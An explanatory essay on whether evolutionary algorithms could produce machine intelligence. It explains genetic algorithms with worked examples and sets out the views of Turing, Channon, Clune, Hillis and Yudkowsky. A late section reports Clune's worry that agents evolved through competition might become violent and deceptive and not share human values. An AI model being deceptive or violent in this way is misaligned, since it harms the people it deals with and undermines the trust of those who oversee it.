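# Evolutionary computation as a route to machine intelligence

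## How evolutionary algorithms work, and what is meant by emergence

Evolutionary computation is a branch of computer science that solves problems by imitating natural selection. A program keeps a population of candidate solutions, makes altered copies of them, scores each copy, and uses the higher-scoring copies to produce the next round. Researchers have worked on such programs since the 1950s, and engineers use them to shape airfoils, lay out circuits and schedule factory work.

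Since Alan Turing, some researchers have also proposed a more ambitious use of the method, which is to produce machine intelligence the way natural selection produced human intelligence, without a plan. The idea appeals to them because nobody would have to understand intelligence first. Others think the field lacks this very understanding, and that a search without it won't produce anything useful. A third group, which includes the companies behind today's leading AI systems, mostly takes neither approach and instead trains large networks by gradient descent, a method from calculus. The question is whether selection can lead to machine intelligence, and if so, which parts of the task it can do.

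### Variation, inheritance and selection

Darwin's mechanism requires that offspring differ from one another (variation), that they resemble their parents (inheritance), and that their differences affect how many offspring they leave (selection). A computer can meet these conditions by copying strings of symbols, changing a few symbols in the copies and deleting the strings that do badly. An *evolutionary algorithm* is any search method built on this pattern. Without inheritance, improvements are lost in the next generation and the search amounts to repeated guessing. Without variation, the population fills up with copies of its best founder and stops improving, and without selection it changes at random.

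The *fitness function* is the rule that scores candidates and so determines which ones reproduce. Biologists use the word fitness a little differently. *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms* (Mitchell, 1996) gives the usual biological definitions as the probability that an organism will live to reproduce, or some function of the number of its offspring. Fitness in nature is therefore a summary of what happens to organisms, whereas in an algorithm somebody writes the scoring rule in advance and the number of offspring follows from the score.

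A fitness function can be very simple. The Panda's Thumb blog post *Antievolution Objections to Evolutionary Computation* points out that for a machine that drills holes in circuit boards, the function need only return the length of the drill's route. It doesn't describe a good route, and it works for any arrangement of holes. The author of the function has to know what counts as better, but doesn't need to know how to achieve it.

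Researchers often picture the scores as a *fitness landscape*, an idea from the biologist Sewall Wright. Every possible candidate is a place on a map, candidates that differ by one small change are neighbours, and the score is the height of the ground. Evolution moves a population uphill. At a local peak, every small step leads down, though there may be higher ground elsewhere. Mitchell warns that this picture oversimplifies biology, because an organism's fitness depends on the other organisms around it, so in nature the landscape changes as the population moves.

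### A genetic algorithm, step by step

The best-known evolutionary algorithm is the *genetic algorithm*, which John Holland invented in the 1960s and developed with his students at the University of Michigan. Holland wanted to study adaptation in general and find out how its mechanisms might carry over to computers, rather than to solve engineering problems. His 1975 book, *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems*, presented the algorithm as an abstraction of biological evolution.

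Before the algorithm can start, somebody has to encode candidate solutions as strings, usually of ones and zeros. Mitchell (1995), in *Genetic Algorithms*, gives the example of a robot that must find its way from the entrance of a room to the exit in at most 100 moves. Two bits stand for each move (00 for backward, 01 for left, 10 for forward, 11 for right), so a string of 200 bits is a complete plan. To score it, the program has the robot follow the plan and measures how far from the exit it ends up. The political scientist Robert Axelrod also encoded strategies as strings, for the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or to defect. His strategies react to the last three turns. Three turns have 64 possible histories, each of which needs a response, and six more symbols cover the opening, so a strategy is a string of 70 symbols with two options at each place.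 That makes 2<sup>70</sup> possible strategies, about a thousand billion billion, which is far too many to try one by one.

With an encoding and a fitness function in hand, the simple genetic algorithm runs as follows.

1. *Initialise.* Generate a population of random strings.
2. *Score.* Apply the fitness function to each string.
3. *Select.* Draw two parents at random, with better odds for higher scores. The same string may come up more than once.
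4. *Cross over.* With a fixed probability, often about 0.7, cut both parents at the same random point and swap the tails. Otherwise copy the parents unchanged.
5. *Mutate.* Flip each bit of the two offspring with a small probability, such as 0.001.
6. *Repeat.* Go back to step 3 until the offspring are as many as the old population. Replace the old population with them and return to step 2.

Each round is called a generation, and a typical run has 50 to 500 generations, or more. Because chance plays a large part, two runs on the same problem will differ in detail, so researchers usually report averages over many runs.

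The most common selection method, called roulette-wheel selection, picks parents at random, with each string's chance of being picked proportional to its score. The expected number of times a string becomes a parent is its score divided by the population's average score.

### Two generations by hand

Mitchell's textbook illustrates the procedure on a toy problem with four strings of eight bits. The fitness function counts the ones, so the best possible string is 11111111, with a score of 8. Here is the starting population:

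| String | Bits | Score | Expected times chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 00000110 | 2 | 0.67 |
| B | 11101110 | 6 | 2.00 |
| C | 00100000 | 1 | 0.33 |
| D | 00110100 | 3 | 1.00 |

The scores add up to 12, an average of 3. Suppose that four spins of the wheel pick B and D as the first pair and B and C as the second. Chance leaves out A, although it scores higher than C. B and D cross over after the first bit. B and C do not cross over, so the program copies them. Mutation then changes two of the four offspring.

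| String | Origin | Bits before mutation | Bits after mutation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | first bit of B, rest of D | 10110100 | 10110000 | 3 |
| F | first bit of D, rest of B | 01101110 | 01101110 | 5 |
| G | copy of C | 00100000 | 00100000 | 1 |
| H | copy of B | 11101110 | 01101110 | 5 |

The total is now 14 and the average 3.5. The population has improved even though it has lost its best member, because a mutation knocked a one out of the copy of B. (Many programs prevent this by carrying the best string over untouched.)

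For the second generation, E is expected to be chosen 0.86 times, F 1.43 times, G 0.29 times and H 1.43 times. Suppose the wheel picks E and F, then F and H. E and F cross over after the fourth bit. F and H are identical, so crossing them would change nothing. Suppose also that no mutation occurs. With 32 bits and a mutation rate of 0.001, only about one generation in thirty has any.

| String | Origin | Bits | Score |
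|---|---|---|---|
| J | first half of E, second half of F | 10111110 | 6 |
| K | first half of F, second half of E | 01100000 | 2 |
| L | copy of F | 01101110 | 5 |
| M | copy of H | 01101110 | 5 |

The total is 18 and the average 4.5, up from 3 two generations earlier. The whole rise in the average came from selection, which picked strings with more ones as parents more often. Mutation only reduced the number of ones, and crossover cannot change the total for a pair of strings in this problem; E and F had eight ones between them, and so do J and K. Crossover did gather ones from two parents into a single string, so J has 6, compared with 3 for E and 5 for F. Researchers disagree about whether crossover does anything as useful on hard problems.

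The example also shows how a small population can get stuck. Every string so far, including the four at the start, ends in a zero. Selection and crossover cannot put a one there, so without mutation this population could never do better than 11111110. With four strings, each with a one in a thousand chance of a flip in the last bit, the first such flip will take about 250 generations on average. Worse, J is now the only string with a one in the first or the fourth place, and the chance that four spins of the wheel all miss it is about one in five. Real runs use populations of 50 to 1,000, which makes such accidents at the start much rarer.

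### The main families

Genetic algorithms and several related methods began separately and have since converged. Mitchell writes that no strict definition separates them, and researchers often use the name "genetic algorithm" for methods quite different from Holland's original.

*Evolutionary programming* is the family of evolutionary algorithms that aimed at machine intelligence from the outset. In *Intelligent decision-making through a simulation of evolution*, Fogel, Owens and Walsh (1965) proposed to reach artificial intelligence by evolving finite-state machines, and they followed the paper with a book in 1966. A finite-state machine has a fixed number of internal states and a table of rules that determines, from its present state and an incoming symbol, which symbol it puts out and which state it enters next. Fogel and his colleagues mutated the table at random, without crossover, ran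 parent and offspring on the same history of symbols, and kept whichever scored better. In their prediction experiments, the machines had to guess the next symbol in a series. One version kept three machines, made one mutant of each and retained the best three of the six. They reasoned that intelligent behaviour depends on predicting the surroundings, so selecting machines for prediction selects for an ingredient of intelligence. In a later study that let the machines carry their own mutation settings, Fogel, Angeline and Fogel recalled that the field's founders had first offered the method as an alternative way to generate artificial intelligence.

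*Evolution strategies* come from German engineering in the 1960s, when Ingo Rechenberg used them to tune the shapes of airfoils and similar devices. Each candidate is a list of decimal numbers instead of a string of bits. Rechenberg's first version had a population of one parent and one mutated offspring. Modern versions try many random changes to the numbers at once and move towards the ones that scored best.

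*Genetic programming* evolves computer programs. Crossover replaces a piece of one program with a self-contained piece of another, so that the result still runs. Arbitrary lines of code cannot be rearranged as freely as the bits in a bit string, so much of the skill is in choosing building blocks that fit together in any combination.

*Neuroevolution* applies selection to neural networks, which are simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. An early example is *The Genesys System*, which evolved simulated ants to follow a crooked, broken trail of black squares across a grid. Each ant was controlled by either a finite-state machine or a neural network. The first controllers were random and could not follow the trail, but after 100 to 200 generations a large fraction of the population followed it almost perfectly. The experiment ran on a supercomputer with about 16,000 processors,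 each with 8 kilobytes of memory.

### Turing's child machine

The idea is older than any of these families. In *Intelligent machinery* (1948), a report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, Turing named "genetical or evolutionary search" as one of the forms of search that might produce intelligence. He proposed a practical version two years later, in the paper that introduced the imitation game, now better known as the Turing test.

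Turing (1950) said he would be surprised if a machine needed more than 10<sup>9</sup> binary digits of storage to play the imitation game well. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he estimated that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if they threw nothing away. A faster method seemed desirable to him, and he suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind instead of an adult's, then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was something like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank pages, so that little would need to be programmed.

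An experimenter could not expect to find a good child machine at the first attempt, and would have to build one, teach it, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared this process to evolution. The structure of the child machine corresponds to the hereditary material, changes to it correspond to mutation, and the experimenter's judgement corresponds to natural selection.

Turing had two reasons to hope that his process would be faster than evolution. Survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure advantages, and an intelligent experimenter can often see them sooner. The experimenter also need not wait for random mutations, because someone who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would fix it. Making such a change is design, so Turing's proposal mixes design with evolution. It is closer to breeding than to natural selection, and it uses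 the experimenter's insight to choose changes that Holland's algorithm leaves to chance.

He also wanted the machine to include a random element. He described learning as a search for a form of behaviour that will satisfy the teacher. When many solutions exist, he thought, a random search may work better than a systematic one, which can spend a long time in a large region that contains none. He noted that evolution also searches at random, and that it could not search systematically because nothing could keep a record of all the combinations of genes already tried.

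Turing also wrote that the teacher of such a machine "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the programmer aims to have a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment.

### Emergence and hand-planned design

Turing contrasted two ways of getting a machine to do something. In *hand-planned design*, the designers work out a system's parts and their purposes in advance. The standard example in artificial intelligence is the expert system, a program that holds specialists' knowledge as if-then rules. A car-repair program might include the rule "if the engine turns over but does not start, and there is fuel in the tank, check the spark." A person wrote that rule and can explain its purpose. Early researchers thought it would be straightforward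 to write down the rules of intelligence in this top-down way. According to Mitchell, by the mid-1990s many had decided that the rules were too complex for anyone to write, and that it was better to work bottom-up, by programming something simple and letting the complexity arise.

*Emergent behaviour* is behaviour of a whole that comes from the interaction of simple parts and that nobody wrote into any of them. Ants looking for food are a common example. An ant that has found some lays a trail of scent on the way home, and other ants tend to follow scent. Ants on a short path come back sooner and so reinforce its scent faster, until most of the colony takes that path, though no ant has compared the routes. Mitchell and Newman (2001), who also cite ant foraging in *Complex systems theory and evolution*, emphasise prediction, describing emergent effects as large-scale behaviours that one cannot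 easily foresee from knowledge of the individual parts alone. This test is slightly different because it depends on how much the observer can work out, and critics of the idea of emergence have used that difference.

"Evolved" describes where a design came from, while "emergent" describes how a behaviour comes about, though people in this debate often confuse the two. An evolutionary algorithm might produce a short sorting program that any student can read line by line, and nothing about how it sorts would be emergent. A programmer can also write the ants' two rules by hand and watch the short path emerge. Mitchell applies the word to the search itself, in which a good solution emerges from the simple rules of selection and random variation. People who want to evolve intelligence usually hope for emergence at both levels, with nobody steering the search or writing the mind it produces.

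### Gradient descent

*Gradient descent* uses calculus to adjust every parameter of a model in the direction that most reduces its error. Suppose a model multiplies its input by a single parameter *w*, and the right answer for the input 2 is 6. The error is the squared difference between the model's answer and the right one, (2*w* − 6)<sup>2</sup>, and its slope with respect to *w* is 8*w* − 24. At *w* = 1 the error is 16 and the slope is −16, so the error falls as *w* rises. The method moves *w* against the slope by a small fraction of it, say 0.05, which gives *w* = 1.8 and an error of 5.76. The next step gives *w* = 2.28 and an error of about 2.07, and further steps bring *w* closer to 3. A neural network has a great many parameters, including one for the strength of each connection, and the chain rule of calculus can be applied efficiently to compute all their slopes in one backward pass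 through the network. Training repeats the step over a very large number of examples. *Large language models*, which write prose and code, get most of their abilities by learning in this way to predict the next piece of text.

When a network is trained like this, people choose its general layout, the examples and the measure of error, but nobody decides what a particular connection is for. Its makers are in much the same position as Turing's teacher. Mitchell groups neural networks with evolution as bottom-up approaches because in both the rules are simple and the designers hope that competence will emerge.

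Yet the network has not evolved either. Ordinary training has no population, no random variation among offspring and no selection between them. It changes a single network in steps computed from that network's errors. The methods also differ in their feedback, since a genetic algorithm receives only a score for each string it tries. The Panda's Thumb illustrates this with an evaluation that returns a number for ranking the candidates, never an instruction such as "flip bit 9". Gradient descent gets the equivalent of that instruction for every parameter at once, provided that the error changes smoothly with the parameters, so that a slope exists.

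Selection can still work where no slope exists, and the two methods are often used in the same project. For instance, the number of layers in a network must be a whole number, so it can't be adjusted by arbitrarily small amounts. Networks in a population can differ in such features, and selection can favour those that learn best. *Evolutionary Computation for the Design and Enrichment of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Poyatos, Del Ser and colleagues, 2024) surveys work in which evolutionary methods configure and improve learning systems of this kind. Turing had a similar division of labour in mind, in which variation and judgement act on the child machine and education supplies the rest.

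## The case for evolving intelligence

*The Evolutionary Emergence route to Artificial Intelligence* (Channon, 1996), a master's thesis from the University of Sussex, describes two ways to get an artificial intelligence. Researchers can try to understand intelligence well enough to program it, or they can build a device that outperforms the specifications they give it. Channon wanted intelligence like that of people or ants rather than that of a chess computer. He expected the first approach to produce plenty of useful software, but he could not conceive of it achieving that kind of intelligence. He therefore favored the second approach, and evolution seemed to him the most promising form of it.

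An ordinary genetic algorithm would not suit Channon's purpose, because someone has to write its fitness function and we can't define intelligence. Natural evolution has no such function, so he proposed removing it and letting the interactions between simulated organisms determine which ones reproduce.

Channon took an example from a 1987 experiment by Sannier and Goodman. Their simulated organisms lived on a grid with two patches of food, one in summer while the other was in winter. Overgrazing or neglect reduced a patch's yield. Two kinds of organism evolved. Farmers stayed in one patch, while nomads circled the world and reached each patch in its summer. Farmers could survive without nomads, but nomads needed farmers to keep the patches from being neglected between visits. Neither kind had been written into the program. Channon calls a result emergent when describing it takes words that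 the description of the parts did not need. An advantage of this test is that it doesn't depend on what an observer manages to predict.

### A world without a fitness function

Channon's own experiment evolved small neural networks without scoring them. It placed the organisms on a square grid, usually 20 by 20, whose opposite edges joined up. Each organism carried a string of bits that encoded rules for growing its network. Growth began with two nodes and ran for four rounds, producing up to 32 nodes. Five of the network's outputs triggered fixed actions: mating with the organism directly in front, killing it, turning left, turning right and moving forward. The network's inputs were copies of the outputs of the organism in front.

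Every organism started with the same string, a single zero. In a typical run, they bred at random until the strings were long enough to hold a growth rule. The early successes spun on the spot, some trying to mate with every neighbour and others killing every neighbour. Organisms that moved forward and killed came next, followed by mixtures of these types. As the killing emptied parts of the world, networks appeared with internal loops that kept them active when no neighbour supplied input. Late in some runs, Channon thought that organisms were using spare inputs and outputs to recognise their own kind, but the networks had too many links for him to be sure. Very effective killers then quickly wiped out most of the population and were themselves killed, he presumed, by killers that only spun. The few survivors had no output for moving, so evolution stopped.

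He called the project a "probable success" and considered some of the behaviour intelligent, if only at a very low level. His point about emergence stands, because nobody had specified the spinners or the loops. But he had specified the five actions and the rules for mating and killing, and those rules made killing so advantageous that it ended the run. Even without a fitness function, the designer still influences the outcome, because the rules of the world determine which behaviours succeed.

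Channon and Damper (2000) sharpened the argument in *Towards the evolutionary emergence of increasingly complex advantageous behaviours*. They call selection by a fitness function "artificial selection" and selection that results from the organisms' own interactions "natural selection", even inside a computer. Artificial selection can only pick out what somebody has specified, so anything else that emerges must come from the interactions. They grant that a fitness function can lead to solutions its author did not anticipate.

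Channon and Damper's best evidence is a failed experiment with simulated fish. In 1996 Zaera, Cliff and Bruten reported that they had tried and failed to evolve controllers that would make the fish swim in schools. They seemed to have failed because they could not write a fitness function that captured schooling, and they argued that writing one can be at least as hard as designing a good controller by hand. They also suspected that their simulation was too simple for schooling to arise. If schooling is that hard to specify, general intelligence must be far harder. Still, Channon and Damper concede that their own system, which had no fitness function, fell short of the goal of ever more complex behaviour.

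Researchers are still testing the idea. In *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness*, Sharma (2026) put agents in a simulated chemical medium where only physical constraints determined which of them survived. Evolution continued without a fitness function, but the agents' complexity reached a firm limit. Letting them alter their surroundings by secreting chemicals did not raise it. Their structure became progressively more complex only after Sharma replaced the fixed-alphabet genome with a small pattern-generating network. In this one system, then, how complex the agents became depended on how the genome described their bodies, though a more complex structure does not necessarily mean greater intelligence.

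### Three claims that need different evidence

People who argue for evolving intelligence tend to make several claims without distinguishing them. They all accept the most modest one, that selection can produce intelligence, because natural selection has already done so. In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) treats life on Earth as proof that a simple algorithm can generate general intelligence, although he allows that building such an algorithm may be impossible.

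Channon, both alone and with Damper, makes the stronger claim that selection can produce what planning cannot. Channon and Damper doubt that human designers could ever build this kind of complex behaviour beyond a rudimentary level. Hannun (2021) agrees with the stronger claim, and one of his reasons for investing in evolution in *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* is that intelligence is too complex to design by hand. Clune does not go this far. He thinks the planned route might succeed, perhaps even first.

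The third claim is that selection is the fastest route. This is a forecast about computing power and research effort as well as intelligence, and someone could accept the other two claims and still reject it. Clune makes this claim with considerable hesitation, and it does not appear in Channon's thesis.

### The stepping-stone argument

Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, who work on evolutionary algorithms, argue in a 2015 book that planning fails for very ambitious goals. Clune retells one of their examples. Suppose somebody tried to breed human-level intelligence from bacteria by selecting the ones that did best on IQ tests. All of them would fail equally, so there would be no basis for choosing among them. The test would become useful only once the population was about as clever as a human child.

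A *deceptive objective* is worse, because its higher scores lead the search away from the solution. Clune gives two examples from technology. Before anyone had thought of a microwave oven, rewarding engineers for heating food faster would probably have produced better stoves. The microwave oven came out of work on radar. Likewise, a search a few hundred years ago for energy sources with lower carbon emissions would not have arrived at nuclear power, which came out of theoretical physics. The stepping stones to such results do not resemble the results, so nobody can identify them in advance by how close they seem to the goal. Stanley and Lehman propose collecting new and interesting things and building on those. Their novelty search algorithm does this by rewarding only new behaviour.

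Gregor and Besse (2021) take the same view in *Self-Organizing Intelligent Matter*, a proposal from the AI company DeepMind. They show that even the objective that seems closest to nature's, rewarding simulated animals for reproducing, is hard to write. A predator might kill its own offspring to improve its chances of producing another, and patching the rule could lead to similar surprises. They also expect any overall objective to shrink the population to a few similar winners, whereas nature maintains an enormous variety at once. Their proposed world therefore has no objective, no built-in individuals and no built-in operation for copying one. Organisms would have to form out of smaller elements and find their own ways to persist. Each element does contain a ready-made neural operation, because Gregor and Besse think intelligence would otherwise take too much computing to reach.

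The stepping-stone argument is strong against steering a long search by a single fixed measure, but it gives less support to selection itself. The people who developed radar and nuclear physics understood a great deal about their work, and other people recognised a by-product as valuable when they saw it. An advocate of understanding intelligence first could use the same examples to argue for basic research, and Clune himself says they show why basic science matters. He also accepts that aiming directly at a goal works well enough when the learner is already close to it.

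AlphaWeek's *Beyond the Turing Test* opens by attributing to Risto Miikkulainen, a computer scientist known for his work on neuroevolution, the view that the main power of AI lies in creating new solutions, not in modelling what people already know. Applied to evolution, this suggests that random variation can reach designs engineers would not have considered, because it is not limited by their habits. This claim is weaker than saying that planning cannot produce intelligence, because engineers might have been able to plan a design even if none of them thought of it. It is also compatible with using a fitness function, since the unanticipated solutions that Channon and Damper mention came from artificial selection.

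### Clune's AI-generating algorithms

Jeff Clune, then at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming, gave the fullest statement of the case. He proposed building an *AI-generating algorithm*, or AI-GA, which would start simple and learn by itself to produce AI at least as smart as humans. He contrasted this with the "manual path", which he thinks most machine learning researchers follow without saying so. In the first phase of the manual path, researchers look for the building blocks of intelligence, such as kinds of memory, forms of attention and methods of exploration. Most papers introduce or improve one block. In the second phase, somebody has to fit the blocks together into a working mind.

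Clune doubts that this will go smoothly. Nobody knows how many blocks are still missing, and a block that works well with some partners may fail with others. A machine made of dozens or hundreds of interacting, opaque parts would be very hard to debug. The most ambitious attempts he knew of had combined about six to thirteen blocks, and their developers could not assess what each block contributed. Another obstacle is social, since science rewards small teams that publish a few papers a year, while the second phase might need something like the Apollo programme.

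Clune's positive argument starts from the history of machine learning, with computer vision as the clearest case. Researchers first tried to program vision by hand. Then they hand-designed detectors for edges and textures and let a learning algorithm work out how to use them. From about 2012 they had enough data and computing power to let the algorithm learn the whole system, and the result performed better and carried over to more tasks. Clune expects the same to happen to the machinery of learning itself, which people still mostly design.

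This history shows learning overtaking hand design, but it doesn't show selection doing so, because those vision systems learned by gradient descent. The evidence closest to Clune's prediction is also dated. In 2019 he pointed out that automated search had found the best network design for ImageNet, a much-studied test of image recognition. Two years later Hannun, who wants more investment in evolution, reported that evolutionary tuning of network designs had given mixed results and that few practitioners used it. Design with human involvement usually did better.

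Clune would accept the point about gradient descent. He argues that AI-GAs are not an "evolutionary approach", because evolution is only one of several methods, including gradient methods, that could drive the outer process. He adds that many people in machine learning had dismissed evolutionary methods, and he did not want them to reject his idea because of its label.

### The three pillars

AI-GAs rest on three lines of research, which Clune calls pillars. The first is learning the network architectures. An outer search proposes layouts, trains a network with each and keeps the layouts that learn best. Clune argues for this because animal brains consist of many different modules wired together in particular ways, and designing such a structure by hand would be daunting.

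The second pillar is to learn the learning algorithms. One method keeps gradient descent but looks for starting weights from which a network can learn any new task of a given kind in a few steps. Another trains a recurrent network on many tasks until its internal activity works as a learning procedure. Clune likes the resemblance to nature, where evolution slowly produced brains that learn fast. He and his colleagues also worked on networks in which some units switch learning on or off elsewhere in the network. They wanted to address neural networks' tendency to lose old skills while learning new ones, and applied the method to a sequence of 600 tasks.

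Clune considers the third pillar, generating the training environments, the hardest and the least explored. A learner needs the right tasks in the right order, and that order depends on what it can already do. People could not write all these tasks by hand. Self-play is a partial solution, because a program that plays against itself faces a stronger opponent each time it improves. This worked for Go and for the video game Dota. But playing Go will not teach a program to drive or to write poetry, so the environment has to change as well. In one early experiment, Clune's group had one network generate training images for a second network, which then had to recognise real handwritten digits. They used gradient descent to adjust the first network according to how well the second one did. A person would not have recognised the images as anything, yet the second network learned four times faster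 from them than from real digits.

### Doing without a definition of intelligence

The digits experiment had a target, but for general intelligence Clune prefers an open-ended process that keeps producing new challenges along with agents that can meet them. He argues that nature works this way. Gazelles create a niche for cheetahs, and cheetahs create one for the microbes that live inside them. In his view, general AI should eventually emerge as the solution to one of the challenges. Nobody would have to define or measure it beforehand, because we would recognize it when we saw it.

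Hannun is less confident about that. He warns that in a very large simulation, it could be difficult even to notice that evolution has begun, and the intelligence that emerged might not be comparable to any we know in animals or humans.

Someone still has to give the generator a measure of which environments are worth keeping, or it may fill the world with tasks that are trivial, impossible or pointless. Clune admits that he doesn't know what this measure should be, but his best suggestion has two conditions. Agents from earlier environments should master the new one faster than agents that start from scratch, which favours worlds with some structure in common. They should also be able to learn something there, which excludes worlds that are too easy or too hard. His team's POET system had already used a difficulty test to generate obstacle courses for simulated walkers.

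The proposal's appeal is that neither condition refers to intelligence, but this also means a process could meet both forever without producing intelligence. Clune himself says that an open-ended algorithm might generate endless musical innovations but never a general AI.

### How much to build in

All proposals to evolve intelligence start with more than raw atoms. Clune expects to supply neural networks, populations and separate niches. Hannun treats how much to supply as a trade-off. The less designers build in, the fewer wrong assumptions they make, but the more computing they need. At one extreme, they set up only simple physical rules, and even self-copying has to emerge. At the other is ordinary machine learning, where people design nearly everything except what the system learns from its data.

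Hannun uses the history of life to look for a compromise between a simple starting point and a short evolution. For any starting point *S*, let *C*(*S*) be the complexity of the most advanced organism at that time and *T*(*S*) the time evolution still needed to reach human intelligence, both suitably scaled. The best starting point minimises *C*(*S*) + *T*(*S*). An earlier start lowers *C* but raises *T*. He finds the best balance around the appearance of large multicellular organisms, roughly 3.5 billion years after the Earth formed. He drew the complexity curve from his own judgement, and the answer depends on how the two terms are scaled, so this is more an illustration than a measurement. The method he favours would begin with copying and inheritance already working and let evolution alter how they work.

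### Speed, cost and danger

Clune thinks an AI-GA is more likely than not to produce general AI before the manual path does, though he is highly uncertain. AI-GAs can use as much computing power as anyone can supply, and he expects the supply to keep growing exponentially. He cites the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that simple methods that exploit more computation tend to work best in the long run. Small teams could also start work on AI-GAs at once, without a project on the scale of the Apollo programme.

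The main argument against evolving intelligence is the amount of computation it requires. The manual path uses computing more efficiently, and Clune expected it to produce better systems in the near to middle term. Natural evolution took an unfathomable amount of computation, but Clune hopes researchers can extract the principles that made it work and so avoid needing a planet-sized computer. He predicts that this would reduce the computation by several orders of magnitude but does not calculate the reduction, and the claim about speed depends on its size. He also argues, more cautiously, that even a 1 to 5 per cent chance of AI-GAs producing general AI first would justify far more investment than they were receiving.

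The forecast is also hard to test. Clune allows that the manual path might need only a few building blocks, but he would count that as support for AI-GAs, since everything else would then be learned from a few simple principles. Large language models are hard to classify because people designed their architecture and training, while gradient descent produced most of the rest. They could be seen as another step in the trend towards learning or as the near-term lead that Clune predicted for the manual path, but in neither case are they evidence that selection is faster.

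Clune also thinks that AI-GAs are the more dangerous path. They are by definition an attempt to start a runaway process, and a researcher who stumbled on the last missing ingredient might not realise it until afterwards. The resulting AI would be less likely to share our values. If its designers copied nature's competition, agents might evolve to be violent and deceptive, because these traits help them survive. The AI would probably be harder to understand than one people had built piece by piece, although Clune notes that existing networks are already hard to understand. He also worries that the simulated creatures might suffer along the way, given how much animals suffered before evolution produced us. He had long discussions with people who thought he should not publish, but did so because he believed society would pursue the fastest path to AI anyway and should know its risks.

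## The case for understanding intelligence before building it

Channon and Clune both see it as an advantage of evolution that nobody would have to define intelligence before producing it. Daniel Hillis, who designed a parallel computer called the Connection Machine, felt the same attraction but distrusted it. In *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior; or, The Songs of Eden* (1988), he imagined a builder who connects many artificial neurons and waits for the network to start thinking once it is big enough, much as water molecules form snowflakes. He called the idea seductive because understanding intelligence is difficult and probably a long way off. But he wrote that the concept of emergence gives no guidance on how to construct such a system and no insight into why it would work.

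Hillis suspected that this obscurity was part of the appeal. People who dislike mechanical explanations of the mind can accept that thought has physical causes and still believe that nobody will trace them. He still thought someone might be able to build an emergent intelligence, and spent most of the essay on what the builder would need to know.

### What Hillis thought could be built

Hillis began with a story, which he offered as an illustration and not as a theory of what happened. In it, apes imitated one another's sounds and repeated the catchier ones, which he called songs, more often. The songs spread, combined and competed for singers, and so they evolved, though at first they were no use to the apes. Then some songs became attached to particular moods or activities. An ape that listened could learn that another had found food or was about to attack, and apes with better memories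 for songs did better. Over time the songs became the symbolic part of human intelligence, meaning its knowledge, customs and methods of thought, while the apes became the large-brained animals that support it.

His plan for a machine follows the story. The builder would make an emergent system to serve as the ape, and people would then supply the songs. He therefore saw no need to choose between emergence and symbolic reasoning, just as biologists don't have to choose between metabolism and genes.

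To decide how big to make the system, Hillis asked how many bits of information a typical person has acquired. The number of synapses, the connections between brain cells, sets an upper limit. He cited an estimate of 10<sup>15</sup>, though much of that capacity might go unused. Testing people on random dictionary words gives a lower limit, as does the game of twenty questions. Twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one thing from 2<sup>20</sup>, so two skilled players must both know about the same million or so things.

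Hillis's most informative method was to multiply the rate at which people memorise things by the time they have had to learn. In experiments with random syllables, the maximum rate was below 100 bits a second. A twenty-year-old who had learned at that rate for sixteen hours a day and forgotten nothing would know less than 50 billion bits. But Hillis knew of no evidence that anyone commits more than a few bits a second to long-term memory, and at two or three bits a second the total is about a billion. He settled on 10<sup>9</sup> bits, plus or minus two orders of magnitude. Turing had given the same number as the most storage a machine would probably need to play the imitation game.

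The estimate covers only what a person learns. It leaves out whatever evolved in the brain to make that learning possible, and anyone who wants to evolve intelligence has to obtain that part.

Hillis also guessed that the machine would have to consult much of its memory several times a second. Allowing for inefficient storage, this meant reading about 10<sup>11</sup> bits a second. Ordinary computers of the time could read less than a thousandth of that, but a Connection Machine with 65,536 processors could do it. By his estimates, computers were already big and fast enough in 1988, and the main thing missing was an understanding of intelligence.

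He thought a builder would probably need to understand some principles of the emergent system, but not all the details. Physicists had done something similar with fluids. They have long had the equations for fluid flow but can solve them only in a few simple cases. But a computer can reproduce whirlpools and turbulence by simulating identical particles that move at a single speed along a hexagonal grid and collide like billiard balls. Real molecules behave quite differently, but the simulation works because it conserves energy and the number of particles. It took physicists who knew a lot about fluids to see that these were the features to keep. Clune hopes to extract a similar list of the principles that made natural evolution work, which nobody has yet.

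Hillis had evolved programs that sort numbers, and he used them to show both the power and the limits of a little understanding. He wrote the simulation but did not know in detail how the programs had arisen or how they worked. If the simulation had failed, he would have had very little idea how to fix it.

He expected an emergent system to be a place where intelligence could grow, without being intelligent itself. People would have to teach it as they teach a child, and the outcome would be uncertain because the system would pick up bad ideas as well as good ones. The result would be a human intelligence living in an artificial mind. He admitted that hope drove him more than the probability of success. Large language models resemble his plan in that they get their knowledge from human writing. But the same training gives them both the knowledge and the ability to hold it, so they have no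 separate counterpart to the ape.

### Whether "emergence" explains anything

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and a founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made a harsher version of Hillis's complaint. In *The Futility of Emergence*, Yudkowsky (2007) argues that believing intelligence is an emergent phenomenon doesn't let anyone make new predictions about real minds. He adds that the usual definition of emergence, taken literally, covers everything bigger than a quark.

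Yudkowsky accepts saying that one thing "emerges from" another when a detailed model accompanies the claim. For example, gravity arises from the curvature of spacetime, and general relativity describes exactly how. He objects when people offer the noun "emergence" in place of a model. As a test, he suggests deleting "emergent" from a sentence, or replacing it with "magical", and checking whether the sentence conveys any less.

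Many readers thought that saying something "emerges" often does rule out other explanations. If a short path emerges from the behaviour of ants, then no ant surveyed the routes and gave orders, and looking for one that did would be a waste of time. Likewise, people who say that intelligence emerged from natural selection are denying that anybody planned it. Defenders of the word also compare it to "recursive", which describes a procedure that applies itself to smaller cases of the same problem. Knowing that a sorting method is recursive isn't enough to write it, but it rules out many alternatives.

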